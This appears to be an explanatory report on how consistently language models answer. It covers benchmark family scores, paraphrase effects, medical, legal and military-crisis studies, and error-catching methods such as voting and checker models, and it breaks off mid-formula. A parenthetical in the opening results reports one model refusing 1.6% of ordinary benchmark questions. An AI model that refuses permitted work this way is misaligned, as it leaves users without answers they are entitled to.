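Each model answered every question six times, without tools. Its score for a question, s, is its pass^4, estimated as the share of groups of four tries that contain only right answers. A model that is right six times scores 1, five times 1/3, four times 1/15, and three times or fewer 0. The family score multiplies the scores of the four questions:

family score = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄

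The score estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four questions in a family four times. One wrong answer among a family's 24 tries lowers the score from 1 to 1/3.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. Of the 18 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score (92.4%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest (18.6%). Each model's margin of error is four to eight percentage points, so the ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain.

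A family score will be lower than the accuracy on a single try because the model has 16 chances to fail. The table compares the actual scores with two predictions. The first treats all 16 answers as independent, so it raises the accuracy on one try to the 16th power. The second treats only the four questions as independent, so it raises the model's average pass^4 to the fourth power. All figures are percentages.

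| Model | One try | If all 16 answers were independent | If the four questions were independent | Actual family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 70 | 90 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 65 | 84 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 59 | 84 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 59 | 81 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 49 | 77 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 34 | 70 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 23 | 59 | 63.0 |
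| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | less than 1 | 8 | 18.6 |

The actual scores are far above the first prediction and, for the leading models, only slightly above the second. A model that gets a question wrong therefore tends to get the same question wrong again, but does nearly as well as usual on the other three in the family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one question. (Claude Opus 5.5 also lost 4.4 points because it refused to answer 1.6% of the time, and a refusal counts as a failure.)

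Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of ability, since in almost every family a model gets at least one of 16 answers right. That is a weak test, because a model can pass it by solving one of the family's four questions and always failing the other three. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%. The difference is so small that most of its wrong answers must come from about 11 questions that it misses nearly every time, and asking again would not help with those. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions that a model never got right in six tries, and the other half came from questions it got right only some of the time.

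Different models also tend to fail the same questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. They failed it in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 failed tries on the other three questions combined. Reviewers had judged this variant clear and consistent with the rest of its family. But people had answered only the seed questions, so the variant's difficulty for people was not measured.

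### Pictures and extra reasoning

The nine best models had family scores of 83% to 97% on questions without pictures and 64% to 89% on questions with them. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers of all 18 models, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72%. These shares are high partly because 58% of the questions include pictures.

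The most common visual mistake was misjudging a position, direction or path, which made up 31% of all wrong answers. Miscounting objects made up 23%. Of the 303 miscounts, 173 were near misses, such as being off by one. Models repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the solution to a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading what had changed, much as earlier models said a five-legged dog had four legs.

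Most of the models can reason for longer before they answer. Longer reasoning greatly improved many scores on mathematics and rule-following but did little for vision, as these family scores show.

| Model | Mathematics and rules, low effort (%) | Mathematics and rules, highest effort (%) | Vision, low effort (%) | Vision, highest effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
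| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2 | 96.0 | 84.3 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8 | 97.5 | 81.8 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 | 97.5 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 62.4 |

Across the 18 models, more reasoning raised the family score by an average of 28.5 points on questions with strict instructions, such as a ban on certain words, and by 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures, the smallest gain of all 20 skills. Written steps let a model keep a running total or check each word against a rule, but they probably can't recover a detail the model missed in the picture. The models also couldn't run code, for example to enlarge part of an image.

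Text questions needed little reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote an average of 204 reasoning tokens per answer at its highest setting and 14 at its low one. Gemini 3.6 Flash's family score was 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort. Someone who uses a chatbot's fastest mode may therefore get much less reliable answers than a published score suggests.

People had trouble with different questions than the models did. On all the seeds written for the test, including those later removed, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and rules (76%). On the final seeds, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and rules.

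### Why the scores are not everyday error rates

The test leaves out every question that the whole panel answered correctly. Suppose people ask 10,000 simple questions, and the whole panel gets 9,900 right every time. Only the other 100 could enter the test. A new model that misses 2.2% of those 100 and none of the rest makes about two mistakes in 10,000 questions, an error rate of 0.02%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true proportion, but they show how far a score on selected questions can be from the error rate in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues also cut each family from five questions to four, usually by dropping a variant that models found easy, unless another had a flaw.

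Selecting questions that panel models failed lowers those models' scores the most. GPT-5.5 was right 84.5% of the time on a single try and had a family score of 51.7%, but some of the questions are in the test because GPT-5.5 failed them. The gap between its scores and those of GPT-6.2 Astra therefore overstates the progress between the two. Of the 18 models in the main results, 16 came out after the questions were complete, so nobody chose the questions to defeat them, although they may share weaknesses with older models.

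Individual people got 90.8% of the final seeds right, which is lower than the single-try scores of the 12 best models. This figure overstates people's accuracy because Kelly and colleagues had removed the seeds that two or more of the four people got wrong. If mistakes were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get four questions all right only 68% of the time. No person answered a whole family, let alone four times, so the test does not show that people would get higher family scores than the best models.

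### The same logic in another form

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, changed the form of a question while keeping its logic the same. They wrote 350 question families, each with a basic question and four reformulations. Models had to reply "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined", and a family counted as consistent only if all five answers were right. They ran the experiments in April 2026, so the models are older than most of those in Google's test.

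Each reformulation column in the table gives the percentage of families in which the model got both the basic question and that reformulation right. Not every reformulation applies to every family.

| Model | Basic question | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning | 96.0 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 | 85.4 |
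| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 92.9 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 | 96.9 |

The contrapositive of "if P, then Q" is "if not Q, then not P", and the two always have the same truth value. In one basic question, the rule is that the ground is wet whenever it rains, it is raining now, and the model has to say whether the ground is wet. The answer, yes, follows in one step. The contrapositive version changes only the rule, to "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." The answer is still yes, but it takes more steps to reach. You have to suppose that the ground is not wet, conclude that it is not raining, notice that this contradicts the fact that it is raining, and reject the supposition.

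The reformulation therefore takes more reasoning than the original, so wording alone does not explain GPT-5.4-mini's lower score on it. The passive-voice questions change the wording but barely affect the logic, and GPT-5.4-mini answered almost all of them correctly. The 98.9% score is also for one answer, while the 60.3% score requires five correct answers. A model that was right 90% of the time on every question, with independent errors, would get all five right only 59% of the time.

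Some of the negated questions are also hard to interpret. The expected answer to "Is the ground not wet?" is "No", meaning that the ground is wet, but in conversation "no" could also mean that it isn't wet.

Turning on reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini a lot but left GPT-5.4's overall consistency at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on families with stacked negations. It fell from 92% to 20% on families about quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"), because it gave the answer "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, none of which matched the answer key. On all the other families combined, reasoning raised its consistency from 85.7% to 97.7%.

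Gu and Chen attribute the collapse to excessive caution about valid inferences with "all" and "some". But logicians disagree about whether one such inference is valid. In traditional logic, "all unicorns have horns" implies "some unicorns have horns". In modern logic it doesn't, because if there are no unicorns, the first sentence is true and the second is false. If many of the questions depend on this step, "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer to them, and part of the collapse comes from an answer key that marks it wrong.

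### Ordinary paraphrases

A fairer test of wording uses paraphrases that don't change the reasoning a question requires. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic checks removed those that were too close to the original or seemed to change its meaning. The models always chose the most likely token, which removed sampling randomness. Small differences between runs can still remain, at least with models that a company hosts.

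Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points when questions were reworded, but this hid changes on individual questions. Qwen3 1.7B correctly answered 16.9% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in their original wording. Its most common result across the paraphrases was also correct for 16.9% of questions. Yet the two results differed on 23.1% of the questions, the highest rate for any model whose accuracy stayed the same. About 5.7% of the questions went from right to not right and as many went the other way, so the changes cancelled out. The remaining 11.7% switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

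Stronger models' results changed less often when questions were reworded. For GPT-4.1, the most common result across paraphrases differed from the original result on 3.1% of the school math problems in GSM8K and 13.9% of the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA. When a question counted as correct only if the model got every wording right, GPT-4.1's score fell from 94.0% to 70.0% on GSM8K and from 38.3% to 25.0% on SimpleQA.

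The stricter measure is very sensitive to bad paraphrases, because a single one can fail a question. When Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs, their judgements matched the automatic checks for 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs. If the other 7.6% had changed meaning and were spread at random, about half of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase among their average of 8.4. Not every fault changes the answer, but this could explain much of the drop to 70%. Several other strong models also scored close to 70%, which could be because they failed on the same faulty paraphrases or because they share a weakness.

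Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with paraphrases that GPT-5 had also approved, which raised agreement with human judgments to about 97.7%. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate then fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. A substantial gap remained between the number of questions that models got right in every wording and the number they got right in at least one, so faulty paraphrases do not fully explain it. Faulty paraphrases are also less likely to explain the SimpleQA result, since people agreed with 96.9% of those pairs.

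Larger models and models that reasoned were more consistent. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3 32B got every wording right for 76.7% of the problems without reasoning and 93.6% with it. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased each SimpleQA question before answering, its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, mainly because it declined to answer much less often.

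When a multiple-choice test compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, the wording of those options can also affect the score. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on a set of English documents and another on the same documents translated into Spanish and back, which changed the phrasing but kept the facts. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the model trained on the original documents scored 72.3% and the one trained on the translated versions scored 70.0%.

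Their method, ParaEval, adds about five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong, and scores the option by whichever phrasing the model finds most probable:

score of an option = highest log P(phrasing given question)

The scores became 70.4% and 70.3%, so nearly all of the gap had come from phrasing. This is a reason to distrust small differences on tests scored by probability, but it doesn't apply to *Humanity's First Exam*, in which models write their own answers. ParaEval also measures whether a model favours the right answer in at least one phrasing, which doesn't help a user who happens to choose a phrasing the model handles badly.

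### Are simple errors still the problem?

Two weeks before Google's test appeared, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick (2026) argued in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that leading models had moved past this kind of failure. After trying Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, he wrote that "the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He had asked it to recreate the poet W. H. Auden's famously demanding 1941 literature course. The model built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major factual errors when he checked it himself and with other AI systems. Its weaknesses were in taste and judgement. The first version was accurate but dull, and the model didn't identify this problem until he pointed it out.

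Some test results support him. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 text-based trick questions, was designed so that people without special knowledge would beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7%, which the project's website once stated was better than every model tested, including a Claude Fable model that scored 81.9%. The project's makers have since crossed that sentence out. On Google's test, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 93.4% of the time on a single try, compared with 85.7% for Fable 5.1.

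But Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer in 5.9% of its tries on Google's questions. Its family score was 83.3% on mathematics and rules and 62.4% on vision. The questions were chosen to be difficult for models, so these figures are consistent with Mollick finding few simple errors in ordinary work. However, at least for pictures, they contradict the broader claim that such errors no longer explain the model's unevenness.

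A handful of projects is also too few to detect rare mistakes reliably. If a model gets one simple question in 100 wrong, someone who asks 50 has about a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes. For the Auden website, the model also used other agents to criticise every word and check the claims against their sources, so they could have corrected simple errors before Mollick saw the result. Kelly and colleagues tested the models without such help, and propose testing whole tasks with tools next.

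## 2024 to 2026: unstable answers in medicine, law and military simulations

Researchers have found the same failures when testing models on questions from medicine, law and military planning, where a mistake could leave someone without treatment, lose them a court case or kill them. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, but a few studies from 2026 used current ones.

### Exam questions without their answers

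MedQA is a standard set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 of these questions ("Reassurance", in one case) with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the altered questions, and six models answered both versions of those 68.

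All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54 and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25 right answers, but the paper's text and table don't match on which model lost how many.

Bedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on familiar answer patterns, since a model that had worked out the right treatment should still answer correctly when that treatment is missing from the options. But the altered questions are also harder. A model can answer the original version by picking the option that looks best, without ruling out the rest, but the altered version requires it to rule out all of them. No doctors took the altered test, so it is unclear how much their scores would also have dropped. The scores of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1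 and o3-mini, fell the least.

### Typing errors in a patient's message

Real patients' messages differ in style from exam questions. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed details of patients' messages that should not affect treatment. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone more hesitant or more dramatic, and added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks. They also put some messages entirely in capitals or lower case. The messages came from 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions on Reddit, none about conditions that depend on gender. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med then recommended whether each patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or receive something like a lab test.

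Models can answer the same message differently each time, so the researchers also reran the original messages and subtracted that variation. On average, changing a message altered the advice about managing at home in about seven more cases per 100 than rerunning it did. Dramatic language had the largest effect, at 13 per 100. Switches towards managing at home rose by 4.6 percentage points, and switches that were wrong according to clinicians rose by 4.1. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a "7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions", but that figure includes switches away from managing at home as well as towards it.

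Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so if models wrongly reduced care more often, they must have made the opposite mistake less often. Suppose 60 of 100 patients need an appointment. With tidy messages, a model wrongly keeps 6 at home and calls in 10 unnecessarily. With typing errors, it wrongly keeps 10 at home and calls in 6 unnecessarily. It is 84% accurate both times, but four more people miss care they need. Gourabathina told MIT News that failing to recommend a necessary visit is much more harmful than recommending an unnecessary one.

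An average also hides cases in which two patients with the same illness received different advice because one of them types badly. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

Average accuracy did fall, by about 7%, in a separate test in which the models made a diagnosis from 1,333 case descriptions with seven kinds of change. In the treatment test, Llama 3 8B wrote some of the altered messages and extracted a "yes" or "no" from every reply. The researchers checked its work by hand, but some of the differences may still come from its mistakes.

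### One slide, several wordings

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions about digital slides of tissue, which pathologists examine to diagnose diseases such as cancer. Rewording the questions did not measurably change any model's accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. When the prompt also had a different opening sentence or told the model to play a role, 25% of the answers changed. If the slides were real cases, these changes would give up to a quarter of patients a different answer without measurably affecting overall accuracy.

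SlideChat, the most stable of the four, may have made little use of the slides. It answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. Its base language model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 43.5% without the slide, and always choosing the most common letter would have scored 40.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that about 31 points of SlideChat's score come from patterns in its training questions. When they replaced the correct option with "none of the above", SlideChat scored below 40.7%.

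A model can give stable answers because it makes little use of information about the patient. Stable answers can also be wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option in all five prompt styles for 77 of 200 MedQA questions.

### Extra fingers and erased polyps

Models also miscount in medical images. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy, using basic questions such as how many fingers a hand has. The models averaged 71% accuracy on the typical images and 28% on the unusual ones. They answered "5" in 74% of cases where a hand had more than five fingers, and "2" in 96% of cases where a patient's kidneys had fused into one.

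These errors resemble the ones models make with five-legged dogs. Three medical students scored 83% on the unusual images, while the best model, GPT-5, scored 44%. Giving three leading models more reasoning changed their scores by no more than four points. When "Unsure" was an option, leading models chose it for only 2.5% of the unusual images.

Horseshoe kidneys, the most common kind of fused kidneys, occur in about one person in 500. Ignoring other kidney conditions, a model that always answered "two" would be right about 99.8% of a random group of people and wrong about everyone with a horseshoe kidney. A surgeon about to operate on one of these people could not rely on the model's high average score.

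Models also have difficulty measuring. In *MedVision* (Yao, Zong and colleagues, 2025), 17 open models estimated the size of tumours and other lesions, and only Gemma 4 had an average error below 100% of the true size, at 73%. A small model that Yao and colleagues trained for the task had an average error of 26%. Letting it run code removed its arithmetic errors, but the average error stayed at 26%, so most of the error came from locating the edges of the lesion.

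Most of the models in these image tests are a year or more old, but Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine commercial models that were current in November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They used software to erase a lesion, such as a polyp, and fill the gap with matching tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. Their measure is:

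evidence sensitivity gap = share answering "absent" after erasing the lesion − share answering "absent" after the control edit

A referral to a doctor counts as "absent". A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always gives the same answer or only detects editing scores 0. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They correctly reported 83% to 89% of lesions in the original images, but also reported a lesion in 41% to 62% of the images where it had been erased. They never reported one in a blank image, so they weren't answering from the question alone.

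The models might have been detecting traces left by erasing the lesions, so specialists examined 36 of the erased images and accepted 20. The models still reported a lesion in 43% of their answers about those 20. Training a small model on edited images reduced its false reports to 10%, but it did no better than before on pairs of unedited frames from the same patient's colonoscopy. It may have learned something about edited images that does not carry over to unedited ones.

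### Five hundred split decisions

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) compares language models to a judge whom the Supreme Court of Virginia removed after he settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 US federal appeals that three-judge panels had decided two to one. OpenAI's o1 summarised the facts and each side's best arguments in five paragraphs, with the names changed so that models would be less likely to recognise the case. The researchers then asked three other models which party should win, 20 times per case at temperature zero.

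The table shows how often a model's 20 answers to a question were not all the same, and how often its answers matched the court's decision. The middle column is a minimum calculated from these results by assuming the worst case, in which the answers split ten to ten on every question where they were mixed.

| Model | Mixed answers (% of questions) | Two runs agree, at least (%) | Matches the court (%) |
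|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6 | 94 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 77 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4 | 73 | 46.4 |

Counting mixed answers is a strict test, because a question counts as mixed if even one of its 20 answers differs from the rest. A model that favours the same party 95% of the time would give mixed answers to 64% of questions, although any two of its answers to the same question would disagree only 9.5% of the time. Many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's mixed results were nearly unanimous, so their true agreement is higher than the minimum. The reasoning model o1, whose temperature users could not set below 1, gave mixed answers to 14 of 50 questions.

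The instability was mostly specific to each model. Only 24 questions produced mixed answers from all three models, though that is about twice as many as chance would predict. One of these questions concerned commercial speech and depended on whether a restriction was broader than necessary. The models' opposite conclusions came from different answers on that point. A legal expert who read pairs of opposing answers found no unsound analysis.

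That finding supports a defence of the models. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that when a legal question allows several approaches, different answers may all be viable, and that answers from human lawyers would need checking too. A lawyer preparing for trial may benefit from seeing both sides argued competently. The defence is much weaker for a system that decides disputes, because two people with identical cases could get opposite rulings by chance.

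### Advice in a Taiwan Strait crisis

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024), five models advised the US president during a fictional confrontation with China over Taiwan. They wrote their own recommendations instead of choosing from a list. Each model answered the same prompt 20 times at temperature 1, and the researchers repeated this 20 times.

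To compare free text, they used BERTScore, which matches each token in one answer with the most similar token in the other, taking context into account. Their inconsistency score is 1 minus this similarity, averaged over all 190 pairs in a set of 20 answers. To interpret the scores, they altered other texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave a score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17 and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or higher to indicate some difference in meaning. All five models scored well above the levels for synonyms and rearranged sentences.

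Two of GPT-4's answers scored 0.73 on a measure of how different two answers are. The measure doesn't show whether the answers contradict each other. One recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more military personnel for now. The other recommended spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences, and letting crews use flares and sound cannons when threatened. But both also called for direct talks and United Nations involvement, and a president could follow much of the advice in both.

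Shrivastava and colleagues also gave the models 20 rewordings of the prompt at temperature zero. Pure rewording caused at most about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2, and far less than a temperature of 1. They make a stronger claim in their summary, that equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than random sampling. The larger effects came from prompts that changed the crisis, the model's role or the country it advised, changes that could reasonably call for different advice.

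A model's general approach can be more consistent than its individual recommendations, so an officer who knows that a model is generally cautious still can't predict what it will recommend in a particular case. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Google's Gemini was consistently ruthless, while OpenAI's models were consistently cooperative.

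### How consistent are doctors and judges?

Human judges are also inconsistent. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that most judges decided similar cases the same way 60% to 80% of the time. Two different judges agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. The models in the legal study gave the same answer at least 73% of the time, but they were given identical text each time, which is an easier test. Some of the judges' similar cases may have differed in ways that justified different decisions.

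Legally irrelevant facts sway judges too. *Judge AI* (2026) discusses experiments by Spamann and Klöhn in which US federal judges were more influenced than law students by how sympathetic the defendant in a war crimes case was. GPT-4o behaved more like the students and was less influenced than the judges.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students on 800 versions of patient cases, with three students reading each version. The students' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for complete agreement), was roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The models usually agreed with one another more than the students did, by about 0.12 on average, though the difference was not statistically significant for changes of gender and tone.

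The study concludes that changes of gender and tone affect models more than people. That conclusion rests on mutual information, which measures how much a decision about the original case reveals about the decision on the altered one. Mutual information is low when nearly all the answers are the same, and the models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that says "yes" to 1% of cases and never changes an answer scores only 0.08 bits, while someone who says "yes" half the time and changes 20% of their answers scores 0.28. The models may therefore look less stable than the students partly because their answers were so one-sided.

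When the students read GPT-4's summaries of simulated conversations with patients, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often than when they read the original case descriptions, and recommended tests and other resources about 20% less often. Different students read the different versions, so disagreement between people explains some changes in individual cases, but it can't easily explain why the average moved so far in one direction. The summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms.

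### Newer models and better baselines

Some recent models have done well on similar tests. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro medical cases in which values conflict. Rewording a case changed their decisions no more often than repeating it word for word, but reversing the ethical considerations changed them much more often. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026), both models answered 15 questions about bird flu 30 times in each of several forms, and their answers kept the same central meaning.

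A model's answers to the same request can be similar overall but differ in details that matter to a patient. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) had models repeatedly write exercise plans for the same patients. Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans had an average similarity of 0.95 out of 1, but 32.5% of its plans for patients with medical conditions did not state the intensity of resistance exercise clearly enough to classify. Two similar plans for the same patient could therefore differ in whether they clearly said how hard to train.

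The test with conflicting values is convincing because it compares rewording with plain repetition. Researchers need to make that comparison separately for each kind of decision. In *Instability Floors* (2026), a clinical agent given the same question twice changed its answer up to eight times as often for some actions as for others. If, for example, its answer changes on 2% of repeats for one action and 16% for another, a 16% change rate after rewording is evidence of an effect only for the first action.

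The advice a patient gets can also depend on which model the hospital uses. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on 1,586 questions based on cancer treatment guidelines. About 21% of answers from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro contained serious failures, such as committing to a treatment too early, compared with 4% to 8% for seven other models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also the most decisive models in the test and among the newest.

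### From test results to harm

Health services already use language models to draft notes and sort patients' messages, and the US military has tested them for planning, so unstable answers could cause harm. But the experiments above measured only answers to test cases. None tracked real outcomes, such as a patient being wrongly kept at home, a client losing a case or a commander acting on bad advice, so they don't show whether or how often such harm occurs.

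The tests also leave out much of what professionals do. A model that must answer "yes" or "no" can't ask a patient how long the pain has lasted. In most proposed uses, a doctor, lawyer or officer makes the final decision and may know things that the prompt omits. But the students who read GPT-4's summaries also made the final decisions, and the summaries changed what they decided. Although these were students working on test cases, the experiment shows how an AI system can affect care even when a person is in charge.

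Supervision is especially unlikely to catch inconsistency, which shows only when someone compares answers. A doctor who reviews a model's advice sees one answer about one patient and cannot know that the model would have advised something else if the patient had written more calmly. Each answer may be reasonable by itself, as the legal expert found when reading opposite answers to the same case.

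## Ways of catching these errors before anyone acts on them

Software can detect an unstable answer by asking the model several times before showing anyone the result. It can also have a program, another model or a person check the answer.

### Taking a vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model solve each problem many times and kept the most common final answer. They used a temperature above zero so that the chains of thought would differ. With 40 solutions per problem, the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. In one problem, Henry stops after 20 miles of a 60-mile bike trip and again 15 miles before the end. PaLM's most likely solution put 40 miles between the stops, but two of its other solutions reached the correct answer, 25, using different reasoning.

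Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent. The majority of three answers is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

If all three answers are right or wrong together, the majority is still right only 90% of the time, and getting it takes three times the computation.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting can produce the right answer even when a model is right only 30% of the time, as long as its wrong answers are all different. But if there are only two possible answers and the model is right 40% of the time, a vote of three lowers its accuracy to 35.2%. Voting therefore helps with random slips but not with a mistake the model makes nearly every time, such as counting four legs on a five-legged dog.

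Forty solutions take about 40 times as much computation as one, although Wang and colleagues found that five or ten gave most of the benefit. Software also has to recognize when two answers match, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays. Accuracy was higher on problems where more of the solutions agreed, so software could pass problems with split votes to a person.

Polling different models may not catch the errors they share. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). However, a user would have to know in advance which model was best. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of those matches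 are due to chance, since multiple-choice questions have few wrong options.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models judging other models' work carried about as much information as two independent voters. A standard formula shows how correlation can have this effect:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine voters, an r of 0.44 leaves two effective votes. More elaborate ways of combining votes, such as giving accurate models more weight, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. Choosing only strong models may not help either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer.

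### Counting with a program

For miscounts in text, a model can write a short program and run it. A prompt in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with the question of how many words in a list have exactly two r's. The words are "error", "correct", "arrow", "berry", "carrot" and "mirror", and one line of Python is enough:

`sum(word.count("r") == 2 for word in words)`

The program reads letters instead of tokens and keeps track of its position, so it gives the right answer, four. It takes almost no compute and works equally well on a list of a million words.

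The model still has to decide to use a program, copy the list correctly and write code that matches the question. The line above would miss a capital R, for example. When Długosz and colleagues had small, older models write programs for school mathematics problems, most of the failures were programs that ran normally and returned a wrong number, which gives the user no sign of an error. A few programs crashed, which would at least alert a user. In one of these, the model had written the digit 0 repeatedly until the number was too large to handle.

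Programs help less with pictures, because something has to recognise the objects before the program can count them. For a similar reason, running code did not make the tumour measurements more accurate overall.

### A second model as checker

Another model can check almost anything, including arguments that no simple program can test. Lu and colleagues found that models gain little from checking their own answers. They also tested checkers from the same family as the solver, such as two sizes of Qwen3, and checkers from other families, which helped most. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Reasoning training made Qwen models more likely to approve wrong answers from their own family, but better at checking answers from other families.

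In this arrangement, the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. Suppose 70% of the solver's answers are right, and the checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is:

(0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 84.7%

If the checker accepts 80% of the wrong answers instead, the result is only 73.5%, barely better than with no check. When Lu and colleagues ran this procedure with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem, the improvement was close to the prediction from a single round of checking. Each attempt requires both a solution and a check, which can easily double the computation.

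A newer study found less benefit from mixing families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. They split this rate of false agreement into two parts:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

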